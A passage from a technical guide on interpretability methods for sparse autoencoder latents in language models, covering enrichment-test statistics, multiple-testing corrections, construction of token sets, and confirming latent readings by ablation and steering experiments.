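A test based on mean scores doesn't need either assumption. Let $\mu$ be the average row of the members minus the average row of the non-members. The difference between their mean scores is $\mu \cdot d_i$. For a random direction of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, this has mean zero and standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing the latent's difference by that standard deviation gives

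$$z = \sqrt{n}\,\cos(\mu, d_i).$$

The test statistic $z$ is a single cosine multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$. In GPT-2 small, $\sqrt{n}$ is 27.7, so a cosine of 0.15 gives a $z$ of about 4.2. About 3 in 100,000 random directions give a $z$ larger than this in absolute value. The enrichment score has no such formula, so testing it requires drawing random directions and computing their running sums. Each token set needs only one round of draws, because the same random scores can be used for every latent.

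Random directions are an imperfect comparison because the decoder directions of real latents are not spread evenly over the space, and neither are a model's activations. If most latents lean towards a few directions that happen to separate the set from the rest of the vocabulary, nearly all of them will look significant, and the result will reflect the layer more than any one latent. It is better to draw random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the layer's decoder directions. The standard deviation in the formula then becomes $\sqrt{\mu^\top C \mu}$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix, and the difference must be measured from its average over latents.

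### Other latents as the comparison

The analyst can also compare the latent with the others in its layer by computing the statistic for all 24,576 latents and noting where this one ranks. This accounts for the peculiarities of the vocabulary and the layer without assuming how directions are distributed. It tests whether the latent stands out from the rest, whereas a comparison with random directions tests whether the geometry of $W_U$ alone could produce the result.

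The two can disagree when many latents do the same thing. If 3,000 latents in a layer favour tokens without a leading space, a typical one of them ranks about 1,500th. Its p-value would be 0.06, even though its effect is real and large, because the comparison group includes the other latents that favour the same tokens.

Ranking latents against each other also can't show how many in the layer are significant, because 1% of them will always rank in the top 1%, even if none is related to the set. One remedy is to fit a normal curve to the middle of the distribution of scores, where most latents are presumably unrelated to the set, and measure how far each latent is from the curve's mean. This fails when a large share of the layer's latents affect the set.

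It is reasonable to use random directions to compute the p-value and the rank among latents to decide which to examine first. Shuffled labels are still good enough to rule latents out when the rows for the set's tokens are positively correlated, as they usually are for similar tokens. The correlation makes the shuffling test's p-values too small, so if a latent still fails the test, there is little evidence that it favours the set.

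Correcting for correlation can also make a test miss true sets. In *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias*, a GSEA procedure that assumed independence found both a true and a false gene set in each of seven datasets. Camera removed the false one in all seven but missed the true one in two. RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)*, which documents the software containing Camera, suggests a fixed correlation of 0.01 as a compromise between strict error control and useful rankings. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain*, a study from November 2026, runs its tests at both 0.01 and 0.05. For the digit tokens, these values would give inflation factors of 17.9 and 85.5, so the choice matters a great deal for a large set. There is less reason to guess the correlation for tokens, because the cosine between their rows can be calculated.

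Goeman and Bühlmann distinguish competitive tests, which check whether a set is more affected than everything outside it, from self-contained tests, which check whether anything in the set is affected at all. They prefer self-contained tests for genes, partly because competitive tests make the analysis a zero-sum contest between sets. Next-token prediction is already such a contest, because a latent can favour a set only relative to other tokens, so every statistic in this section is competitive. A self-contained test would also reject its null hypothesis for practically every latent, because hardly any token score is exactly zero.

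### Testing thousands of latents

An analyst rarely tests just one latent. Suppose that 25,000 latents, none of which has anything to do with a set, go through a test at the 5% level. Even if the p-values are perfectly correct, the expected number of false positives is

$$25{,}000 \times 0.05 = 1{,}250.$$

Suppose 500 of the 25,000 latents do favour the set, and the test finds them all. The other 24,500 produce 1,225 false positives, so 71% of the 1,725 hits are wrong.

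The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Each latent then needs a p-value below 0.000002. This keeps the chance of any false positive under 5%, but it can discard most of the real effects. Subramanian and colleagues started with a criterion of this kind and found no significant results in many applications.

They replaced it with the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the hits. At a rate of 5%, the analyst accepts that about one hit in twenty is wrong. In the example, if the test still found all 500 real latents, it would also return about 26 false ones instead of 1,225.

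The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/M$, and counts the first $k$ results as significant. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014 and 0.03, with the other six above 0.1. The first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. The third p-value is the last one below its limit, so the first three results count as significant, even though the second p-value is above its own limit. Bonferroni, which applies the limit of 0.005 to every test, would keep only the first.

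GSEA estimates the false discovery rate directly from its shuffled data. It first divides each enrichment score by the average score of the same sign that the set gets after shuffling, which puts sets of different sizes on the same scale. Then, for a given normalised score, it divides the share of shuffled scores at least that high by the share of real scores at least that high. If 0.1% of the shuffled scores and 2% of the real ones reach some value, the estimated false discovery rate there is 5%. GSEA does this separately for positive and negative scores. TSEA could use scores from random directions instead of shuffled ones.

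Subramanian and colleagues report gene sets with a false discovery rate of up to 25%, because they use the results to choose hypotheses for further work. A similarly loose limit would suit a first pass over latents if researchers then test every hit with an intervention, but it would be too loose for labels that nobody checks.

The number of tests must include everything the analyst tried. Testing five token sets on 24,576 latents makes 122,880 tests, and trying three statistics on each triples that. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* combined 57,594 tests into one correction, so these numbers are within the normal range for genetics. Running many tests also requires many random draws. With 1,000 draws, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, and in 25,000 tests the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold doesn't reach 0.001 until the 500th-smallest p-value. A set that only 20 latents favour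 could therefore never produce a hit. Drawing a million random directions would solve this. Scoring them all for GPT-2 small takes about four seconds on a processor that does $10^{13}$ multiply-adds a second, although sorting the lists takes longer.

None of these corrections work if the p-values themselves are wrong. Bonferroni is the strictest method in common use, but with an inflation factor of 85.5, about 61% of unrelated latents would still have a shuffling p-value below its limit of 0.000002. This would produce about 15,000 false positives.

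### What Bloom and Lin's plots show

Bloom and Lin did not compute p-values, which they thought were more rigorous than such early work required. They also skipped the false discovery rate for lack of time, but said that anyone using the method at scale should include it. They proposed no threshold for significance. They plotted the enrichment scores, labelled the top three latents for each set and examined those individually. Their results therefore rank candidate latents but do not show how likely each score is to arise by chance.

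They also tested only the 5,000 latents with the most positive skewness, to keep the plots manageable. This doesn't bias a shuffling test, because moving scores between tokens leaves the skewness unchanged. But it excludes latents with a long left tail, which are most likely to suppress a small set of tokens.

The post's description of the vertical axis is confusing. It gives the height of each point as −log10 of the enrichment score and says that high points are significant, but for scores between 0 and 1, this formula puts the strongest results at the bottom. A score of 0.5 would have a height of 0.30, and a score of 0.98 a height of 0.009. The description probably carried over from genetics, where plots of this kind (called Manhattan plots) normally show −log10 of a p-value, for which smaller values are more significant.

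Their tutorial notebook, which the blogger 이게될까 (2024) reproduces with Korean comments in *SAE tutorial*, uses a different formula. Before drawing its scatter plots, the code replaces each enrichment score $x$ with $-\ln(1-x)$. This puts strong results at the top, since a score of 0.5 is plotted at 0.69 and a score of 0.98 at 3.9. The code for the Manhattan plots is in a separate library that the notebook calls, so the notebook shows the formula only for the scatter plots. The same formula would also fit the post's statement that high points are the strong ones.

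The quantity $1-x$ in this formula is not a p-value, though it resembles one. In the ten-token example, it is 0.286 for the unweighted score, while the p-value from relabelling is 0.083. If the scores keep their sign, as in GSEA, the formula also turns 0.98 into 3.9 but −0.98 into only −0.68, so strong suppression would appear close to zero. A better way to find suppressed sets is to plot the raw enrichment scores or use a formula that treats both signs alike.

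Anyone reusing the code should also check which SAE it loads. The version that 이게될까 reproduces loops over all twelve layers of GPT-2 small but requests the layer 0 SAE each time and stores it under the current layer's name. If the code is run as printed, its "layer 8" results would be for latents from layer 0.

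## Choosing token sets and checking the results

An enrichment test covers only the token sets someone chose to test, and its result depends on whether those sets contain the right tokens. Bloom and Lin built their sets using text patterns, a grammar tool and a collection of first names. The five latents they then examined show that such sets can mislead.

### Patterns, tags and outside lists

These are the main sets from *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, apart from the names:

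| Source | Set | Tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | Starts with a space | 33,135 | " token" |
| Text pattern | Starts with a capital | 16,777 | "Token" |
| Text pattern | All capitals | 2,775 | " TOKEN" |
| Text pattern | All digits | 1,691 | " 111" |
| Text pattern | Punctuation | 529 | " )" |
| Tagger | Past participles | 2,007 | " pledged" |
| Tagger | "-ing" forms | 1,873 | " having" |
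| Tagger | Base forms of verbs | 413 | " take" |
| Tagger | Past-tense verbs | 216 | " remained" |

Text patterns are the most exact source of token sets, but they match tokens as the tokenizer stores them. GPT-2's tokenizer stores a leading space as the character Ġ, which Python treats as a letter. In the copy of the tutorial notebook by 이게될까, the punctuation pattern accepts only tokens without letters, digits or spaces, so it would reject " )", the post's own example for that set. The notebook also has sets for tokens of one to five characters. Its four-character pattern accepts " the" because Ġ can count as the fourth character, so " the" is in both the three-character and four-character sets. Printing a random sample of each set, along with a few tokens that should be in it but aren't, catches most errors of this kind.

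The grammatical sets come from the part-of-speech tagger in NLTK, a Python library for language processing. Bloom and Lin call these sets highly imperfect because the tagger wasn't designed for single words, let alone word pieces. It found almost five times as many past participles as base forms, which suggests errors, since every participle has a base form that is usually shorter and so at least as likely to be a single token. The tagger probably labelled many base forms as nouns, since words like "plan" can be either. This might also explain why base forms had lower enrichment scores than the other verb sets, including the smaller past-tense set. Bloom and Lin suspected an effect of tokenisation but weren't sure.

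For names, they used the 300 most common American boys' names and the 300 most common girls' names. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers meaning more broadly, using WordNet, an outside database that groups English words by sense. The paper uses 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals, each with at least 20 whole-word tokens.

They studied how the unembedding matrix develops during training, but their method can also check a token set. For each category, they trained a linear classifier on two thirds of the centred rows of $W_U$ and tested it on the remaining third. In the fully trained Pythia-160M, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on members and non-members) was 0.874, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.841 when they kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" on the same side of the split. A latent's plain scores are also a linear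 function of the rows, so if a classifier like this can't separate a set from other tokens, no latent is likely to favour the whole set cleanly.

### Which latents to test

Bloom and Lin tested their token sets on the 5,000 latents with the highest skewness, about a fifth of the layer. This filter tends to leave out latents that suppress a small set of tokens. It also tends to exclude latents that promote a very large set, such as the tokens that start with a space, because their scores skew to the left.

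The 5,000 latents probably include many that suppress leading spaces and few that promote them, so using them to count the latents that promote leading spaces would give far too low a number. It is safer to compute enrichment scores for every latent and then plot only the extreme ones in each direction.

### Five latents from layer 8

On its Neuronpedia dashboard, latent 89 appears to promote two-letter capitals with a leading space. It also scored highly on the all-capitals set. To compare the two descriptions, Bloom and Lin split its histogram into tokens inside and outside that set. Many different all-capitals tokens had high scores, so the broader description fits better. The activating text also supported this description, because the latent seemed to improve the model's predictions before all-capitals tokens in general.

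This plot is worth making for every high enrichment score, because it shows whether the whole set has shifted or only a few members have extreme values. For latent 89, an analyst could also plot two-letter and longer capitals separately to see whether the latent promotes the two-letter ones more strongly or they just happen to fill the top of the list.

Latent 5382 had the highest enrichment score of all, for "-ing" verbs, and its top ten tokens showed no narrower theme. In the split histogram, a few members of the set were far to the left of the rest, including " Viking", "Ring" and "String". These are not "-ing" verbs. The tagger had mislabeled them, so their position is consistent with the latent promoting "-ing" verbs.

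The tagger's design helps explain this mistake. Honnibal and Duong (2015), in *Source code for nltk.tag.perceptron*, describe it as a port of a tagger that Honnibal wrote for another library, TextBlob. According to a guide to the original from the software company Explosion, the tagger converts each word to lower case and looks at the word itself, its first letter, its last three letters, and the surrounding words and tags. A token on its own has no useful neighbours, and lower case removes the capital that marks "Viking" as a name. If the word was rare in the training data, the ending "-ing" is the main clue left. Even on whole sentences, the tagger's accuracy fell from 96.8% on newspaper text to 91.8% on web text.

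Tokens that don't belong in a set can lower its enrichment score a lot. If 10% of the 1,873 "-ing" tokens were mislabelled, and a latent ranked all the correct ones above every other token, the unweighted score would be 0.90 instead of 1. An analyst should read the lowest-scoring members and decide whether the set or the interpretation of the latent is wrong. Wrong tokens can be removed as long as the corrected set is used for every latent, because removing them for only one would fit the set to the result.

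Latent 18006 scored highly on both past participles and past-tense verbs. These may not be separate findings, because most English verbs use one form for both. "Pledged" is a participle in "they have pledged" and a past tense in "they pledged". The tagger gives each word only its single best tag, so the two lists may have no tokens in common even though their meanings overlap, in which case deleting shared tokens would change nothing.

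A better test uses only verbs whose past tense and past participle differ. Bloom and Lin suggest "began" against "begun" and "saw" against "seen", though they didn't run the comparison. With a few dozen such pairs, an analyst can subtract the participle's score from the past-tense score in each pair. If the differences were consistently positive and larger than those for random directions, that would mean the latent promotes the past tense more than the participle. Differences around zero would support the label "past forms of verbs".

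Sets can also share tokens. All 2,775 all-capitals tokens are among the 16,777 that start with a capital. If a latent ranks the all-capitals tokens first and orders everything else at random, the larger set will also appear enriched.

| Set tested | Ranking | Unweighted enrichment score |
|---|---|---|
| All 16,777 that start with a capital | Whole vocabulary | 0.17 |
| The 14,002 that are not all capitals | Whole vocabulary | −0.08 |
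| The 14,002 that are not all capitals | Vocabulary without the all-capitals tokens | About 0 |

The first score is well outside the range for random sets of that size, so the latent would seem to favour initial capitals in general. The second is outside the range in the other direction, because the all-capitals tokens are now non-members at the top of the ranking. Only the third test gives the right answer, because the overlapping tokens have to be removed from the ranking as well as from the set.

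Bloom and Lin found the other two latents by plotting each latent's score for boys' names against its score for girls' names. Some latents scored highly on both and probably promote names in general. More latents stood out for girls' names than for boys'. The notebook labels a latent when its two scores, transformed by $-\ln(1-x)$, differ by more than 2.9. A latent that scores 0.5 on one set must score more than 0.97 on the other to be labeled.

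Latent 2896 stood out for boys' names, but the names were not its most promoted tokens. Titles such as "Mr" and less common male names, neither in the set, also scored highly, and its ten lowest-scoring tokens were mostly about women. In text, it often activates on punctuation after "he" or "his". Bloom and Lin concluded that it is strongly related to gender but isn't a name latent. A set can score highly because the latent promotes a broader category that includes it, so it helps to read the non-members that outrank the set's own tokens.

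The comparison between boys' and girls' names is also ambiguous, because a latent can raise boys' names relative to girls' names either by promoting the boys' names or by suppressing the girls' names. Comparing each set with a neutral one, such as surnames, would separate the two cases.

Latent 18206 promotes girls' names, including many outside the 300 in the chosen set, such as " Nicole", " Louise" and "Lynn". Bloom and Lin took this as a sign that better token sets could give stronger enrichment scores. However, leaving names out of the set lowers the running-sum score much less than including wrong ones. If 300 unlisted names were mixed evenly with the 300 listed ones at the top of the ranking, the unweighted score would still be 0.99, because each unlisted name subtracts only 1/49,957. The result of a test that counts set members among the top 300 tokens would fall far more, from 300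 to about 150.

The text that activates latent 18206 complicates its label. The latent is active on female names, most strongly on the second part of a name that the tokenizer has split. For example, the tokenizer splits "Carole" into " Car" and "ole", and the latent is active on "ole" there but not on "ole" alone. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the high scores for girls' names may partly reflect the latent's input rather than what it promotes, unless another girl's name often comes next in these passages.

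### Matched sets

The tokens in a set often share a form as well as a meaning. Suppose all 300 names in a set start with a space and a capital letter, and a latent ranks the 10,000 tokens of that form first, in random order. The set then gets an unweighted enrichment score of 0.81, although the latent does not distinguish names from other capitalised words.

In their WordNet study, He and colleagues used three controls for this problem. They trained classifiers on token metadata alone (frequency, length, row length, spacing and type), on random token sets matched to the real ones, and on labels shuffled among tokens with similar metadata. Early in Pythia-160M's training, metadata alone predicted some categories well. By step 1,000, about 0.7% of the way through training, all 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both the matched sets and the shuffled labels.

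Matched sets are just as useful for enrichment tests. The analyst replaces each name with a random token that has the same leading space and capitalisation and a similar length and frequency, then computes the substitute set's enrichment score. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a range of scores to compare with the original. In the example, the substitutes would also score about 0.81, which would show that the result doesn't depend on the tokens being names.

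Comparing the set with matched sets tests whether the set's meaning matters or only its form. This complements the comparison with random directions, which tests whether the latent's effect on the set is unusual, given how similar the rows of the set's tokens are.

### Learning sets from the model

People can only test categories they have thought of. Bloom and Lin suggested two other ways to find token sets. A language model could identify sets in lists of promoted tokens, or the sets could come from an SAE on the residual stream before GPT-2 small's first layer. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the latents of this SAE break the rows of $W_U$ into shared parts, and each latent yields a group of tokens. Bloom and Lin point to several latents for different groups of digits. In a model with separate matrices, such an SAE would describe the input embeddings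 rather than $W_U$.

Sparse Readout Prism (SRP), which He and colleagues introduced in 2026, avoids this limitation by training the SAE on the unembedding rows themselves. Each row is one training example, so the method needs text only to decide which rows matter most. After centring the rows and scaling them to equal length, it learns a dictionary of directions $g_j$, called readout features, and writes the row for token $t$ as

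$$w_t = \bar{w} + \sum_j z_{t,j}\, g_j + r_t.$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average row, $z_{t,j}$ is the amount of feature $j$ in the token's row, and $r_t$ is the error. In the main experiments, at most 256 features are active per token. The training loss penalises errors in the rows and in the logit of whichever token the model ranks first on a sample of English text.

Each readout feature defines a group of tokens, the ones that have the most of it. In Qwen3.5-2B, one feature has "mosquito", "flea", "malaria" and "bug" among its top tokens, and another has "defect", "flaw", "fault" and "bug". A token can therefore be in several groups, one for each of its senses. Looking for the rows nearest to a token is less informative. When He and colleagues searched near the difference between the rows for "bug" and "insect", they found mostly spelling variants such as "Bug" and "bugs", with related words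 like "debug" and "glitch" further down.

To test the dictionaries, they reconstructed 8,009 logit differences between pairs of tokens or groups in six models. They counted a reconstruction as a success if it had the right sign and an error below half the true difference. SRP succeeded 72% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, which was 9 to 17 percentage points more than the best of six simpler methods. The features also distinguished the senses of ambiguous words in sentences. With eight features per sense, balanced accuracy was 90% in Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 41% after shuffling the training labels.

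Good reconstruction of the rows doesn't guarantee good predictions. For Gemma-4-E2B, the dictionary explained 83% of the variance in the rows, but replacing $W_U$ with the reconstruction preserved the top token in only 33% of cases. For Qwen3.5-2B, the figures were 85% and 89%.

Retraining the dictionary with a different random seed also changes the groups. He et al. compared the groups that different runs produced for the same side of a token pair, and on average only 21% to 24% of the combined tokens were in both. The tokens that two runs shared were fairly stable, since a third run recovered 72% to 75% of them, compared with 43% to 49% for a method based on nearest rows. Features often split differently between runs, so recovering most of one feature's top tokens took up to three features from another run. A cautious analyst would train two or three dictionaries and keep only the tokens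 that recur.

Another experiment suggests that readout features can extend a short word list. He et al. picked features using five swear words and subtracted them from the model's final state. This reversed the preference in all 23 cases where Qwen3.5-2B had preferred a swear word outside the original five to an alternative, while lowering the scores of the five words reversed none. But in Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the simpler method of subtracting the average of the five words' rows worked better than SRP.

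He and colleagues did not apply their features to SAE latents or run enrichment tests, so what follows is an inference from the algebra. Multiplying the equation for $w_t$ by a latent's decoder direction $d_i$ splits its token score into

$$s_{i,t} = \bar{w}\cdot d_i + \sum_j z_{t,j}\,(g_j \cdot d_i) + r_t \cdot d_i.$$

The number $g_j \cdot d_i$ is how strongly latent $i$ pushes readout feature $j$. Suppose it is 0.1 for an insect feature and 0.5 for a defect feature. Leaving out the average row and the error, three tokens would score as follows:

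| Token | Insect feature | Defect feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| " mosquito" | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| " bug" | 2 | 3 | 1.7 |
| " flaw" | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |

The high score of " bug" comes almost entirely from the defect feature, so this latent should count as evidence for a set of defects, not a set of insects. A plain list of top tokens can't separate the two contributions to " bug".

Token sets for an enrichment test must be fixed before anyone looks at a latent, and those built from readout features are, because the features come from $W_U$ alone. But they make the problem of correlated tokens worse, because tokens that share a feature have similar rows in $W_U$ by construction. It is simpler to skip the token set and compare the cosine between $g_j$ and $d_i$ with its values for random directions.

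A dictionary of 65,536 readout features and an SAE of 24,576 latents give 1.6 billion pairs. Even after a Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons, a cosine of about 0.15 in 2,048 dimensions would be significant, if random directions are a fair baseline. Some matches would reflect the form of tokens rather than their meaning. Of 99 feature labels that the researchers audited, 14 described casing, spacing, punctuation or word pieces. Fitting one dictionary took them 6 to 12 hours on a single GPU.

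SRP also revealed a problem with token sets in a single language. He et al. fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same states of Ministral-3-8B. The top tokens differed for 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with only 1% to 10% for two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language. In Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK gave "London" with one lens and "伦敦", the Chinese for London, with the other, although the same readout feature contributed most to both. The experiment used whole states, but corrected scores for latents could vary in the same way. If so, an English token set could be enriched under one lens and not the other. Adding translations would then make the result depend less on the text used to fit the lens.

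## Confirming a reading by changing the latent's activation

Token scores and enrichment tests are computed from the weights alone, so a latent can score highly on both and still barely affect the model's output. To measure its effect, an analyst changes the latent's activation, runs the rest of the model and compares the logits before and after. Ablation sets the activation to zero, which shows how much the latent contributes to the output on a text where it is active. Steering sets the activation to a chosen value to show what effect the latent can have, even on a text where it is normally inactive. Both measurements include how later layers respond to the change, which token scores leave out.

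### A protocol

1. Choose the tokens before running anything. Take a handful that the reading predicts, and some control tokens of the same form and similar frequency whose scores are near zero.
2. Choose the prompts. Ablation needs text in which the latent is active, including text where it is only weakly active. Steering also works on neutral openings such as "In my experience,".
3. Run the model with and without the change, and record the signed change in each token's logit. If the latent promotes a token, ablation should lower its logit and upward steering should raise it.
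4. Subtract the median change over the whole vocabulary from every change, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) does, to remove any shift that all logits share.
5. Repeat the test with a comparison latent that is active at the same position and adds a vector of similar length, $f_i\|d_i\|$.
6. Correlate the predicted changes with the measured ones. For an ablation, the token scores predict a change of $-f_i s_{i,t}/r$.

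In an invented example, a latent seems to promote drinks. Its activation is 10 and the norm's divisor $r$ is 5, so the predicted change is −2 times the score. The median change over the vocabulary is +0.3.

| Token | Score | Predicted | Measured | Measured minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " coffee" | 0.9 | −1.8 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| " tea" | 0.8 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| " soda" | 0.6 | −1.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
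| " chair" | 0.1 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| " river" | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| " Monday" | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.4 |

The raw logit of " soda" goes up, but by less than the logits of most of the vocabulary, so " soda" falls relative to them, as predicted. The correlation between the predicted and corrected changes is 0.93, and the rank correlation is 0.89. These values overstate how well the prediction matches, because two well-separated groups of tokens produce a high correlation even when the order within each group is random. For this reason, it helps to calculate the correlation within the predicted tokens as well.

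If the predicted and measured changes disagree, the normalisation or the later layers could be responsible. Path patching can distinguish these causes because it changes only what one component sends directly to the output and leaves every other component's input unchanged. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) used it to check logit lens results for neurons in one of GPT-2's later MLPs. The two methods gave essentially the same pattern and differed only in magnitude. In that case, at least, the normalisation caused little distortion, so a large disagreement in a full ablation would more likely come from later layers.

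A weak result doesn't prove that the latent has no role, because other latents may have the same effect. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied three Qwen3-1.7B latents that all seemed to steer text toward the same philosophical style, though their decoder directions were nearly perpendicular. Steering the model away from any one of them left its recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but steering it away from all three filled these texts with placeholder words. This intervention was stronger than ablation because it subtracted a fixed vector at every position, even where the latents were inactive.

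The size of the push doesn't explain the placeholder text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also pushed along random directions, at a strength that distorted the residual stream as much as the three latents together. Their detector found placeholder text in 6 of 2,400 completions with random directions, compared with 7 of 72 with the three latents. The random directions still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so they are useful for comparing kinds of damage but are a poor substitute for a baseline with no intervention.

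### Keeping the reconstruction error

If the analyst sets a latent to zero, decodes again and puts the result back into the model, the model loses the SAE's reconstruction error as well as the latent's contribution. The measured change then includes the effects of both losses.

For example, suppose the real activation is (3, 1), its reconstruction is (2.5, 1.4), and a latent contributes (1, 0) to both. Ignoring normalisation and later layers, the real activation gives a logit of 5 to a token whose row in $W_U$ is (1, 2).

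| State | Vector | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | (3, 1) | 5.0 |
| Real activation without the latent | (2, 1) | 4.0 |
| Reconstruction | (2.5, 1.4) | 5.3 |
| Reconstruction without the latent | (1.5, 1.4) | 4.3 |

The latent contributes 1.0 to the logit. Comparing the first row with the last gives a drop of only 0.7, because removing the error adds 0.3. Comparing the last two rows gives the correct 1.0 here, but in a real model the later layers would be processing a state that the model never produced. The best method is to subtract $f_i d_i$ from the real activation, which keeps the error in both runs. The error may still contain some of what the latent represents, in which case the ablation removes only part of what the latent represents.

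*SAEs Are Good for Steering* instead changes one latent's activation, passes on the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, and compares the result with the unmodified model. Its measurements therefore include the effect of dropping the error. This probably matters little at the large steering strengths the paper uses, but it could easily obscure a small effect.

### How strongly to steer

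Steering strengths are hard to compare across models because residual stream vectors differ in length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the average length at the layer they steered was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. An added vector of length 10 is 0.6% of the average length in Qwen3-1.7B and 29% in Llama 3.1 8B. It's therefore better to give the strength as a multiple of the latent's usual activation or as a fraction of the residual stream vector's length.

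Steering strength also affects what the test measures. Lee and colleagues explain the difference using the curve of a logit against the latent's activation. A derivative is the curve's slope at one point, while ablation and steering each give the slope of a straight line between two points on the curve. Suppose a token's logit is 0 when the latent is inactive, 2 at its usual activation of 4, 3 at an activation of 10 and 1 at an activation of 40. Ablating the latent lowers the logit by 2, or 0.5 per unit of activation. Steering from 4 to 10 raises it by 1, or 0.17 per unit, and steering from 4 to 40 lowers it by 1. All three measurements are correct, but someone who ran only the last would conclude that the latent suppresses the token.

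In practice, the sign of a steering effect can be stable. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) predicted the effects of steering for pairs of a task and a latent, and compared them with the measured effects. In one group of 756 pairs, the predicted sign was right for 753 with a push of 2 standard deviations and for 712 with a push of 10. In another group of 380, it was right for at least 379 across the same range. Coefficients estimated from data without any intervention had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of pairs. The steering predictions aren't token scores, so the result is better evidence about the stability of steering effects than about the logit lens.

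Generated text can change more abruptly. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on its activating text. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Steering up by 500 replaced the disclaimers with a contemplative, philosophical voice, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At 1,000, there were no disclaimers. A single run at either strength would have suggested that the latent suppresses disclaimers.

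They also found that common checks for broken text, which look for loops and unusual lengths, can miss a drop in word variety to a third of normal. Tests on next-token logits don't generate text, so they don't need such strong steering. A sensible series starts with ablation, then a small increase, then the highest activation the latent reaches in real text. Results beyond that range describe a state the model doesn't normally enter.

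### Ablating latents with coherent top tokens

Liu and Deng tested whether the latents that pass their coherence rule affect the output. They sampled 100 such latents from each of eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight of Llama 3.1 8B. For each latent, they took the Neuronpedia passage that activates it most strongly and cut it off where the activation peaks. They then set the latent's activation to zero and measured how much the logit of its highest-scoring token changed.

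They ran the same test on a comparison latent that had failed all three parts of the rule. It had to be active at the same position and have a decoder direction within 5% of the first one's length. Such a partner existed for between 51 and 99 of the latents in each layer. These are six of the 16 layers they tested:

| Model and layer | Pairs | Median absolute change, coherent | Median absolute change, comparison | Coherent latent's change larger |
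|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 5 | 89 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 20 | 93 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 40 | 83 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 | 92 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 24 | 62 | 3.74 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 30 | 51 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16, the median logit change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the coherent latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents. The coherent latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. With the other logits fixed, a change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by about 1,200. The coherent latents also changed the whole next-token distribution far more, with a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.02 to 0.38, compared with at most 0.005 for the comparison latents. The divergence result matters because, unlike the change in a single logit, the divergence is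 unaffected by any shift that all logits share.

The comparison favors the coherent latent in two ways. First, equal decoder lengths don't guarantee equal contributions to the residual stream, which also depend on activation. The coherent latent is at the peak of its most activating passage, while its partner only has to be active there. Second, the test measures both effects at the coherent latent's top token, where there is no reason to expect a large effect from the partner. A stricter test would match the latents on $f_i\|d_i\|$ and measure each one's effect at its own top token.

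The results are also all absolute changes, so a rise in a token's logit counts the same as an equal fall, even though ablating a latent that promotes the token should lower its logit. This matters most in Gemma's early layers, where tied embeddings often put a latent's input tokens at the top of its list. The effect of 1.36 in layer 5 shows that the latents there influence those tokens' logits, but not whether they promote them.

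The experiment also doesn't test whether the top tokens are right for latents without coherent tokens, since these latents appear only as comparisons. Every passage is the one that most strongly activates the latent being tested, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary text.

### Signed changes in ordinary text

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues tested both the direction of the change and ordinary text. They studied single-token latents, which activate almost only on one word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "Triangle". They screened 3.9 million latents from six models for this property. For the ablations, they picked latents whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's input embedding than to any other's, which left between 1 and 328 latents per layer.

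Cho and colleagues ablated each single-token latent at every position where it was active in 4,096 128-token passages of web text. They subtracted $f_i d_i$ from the real activation, which keeps the reconstruction error, and recorded the signed change in the logit of the latent's token. For comparison, they ablated randomly chosen latents with average activations within a factor of two, at the same positions. They tested every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE, 208 layers in all. In 178 of these layers, ablating the single-token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating the comparison latents, after correction for multiple tests.

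| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median logit change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
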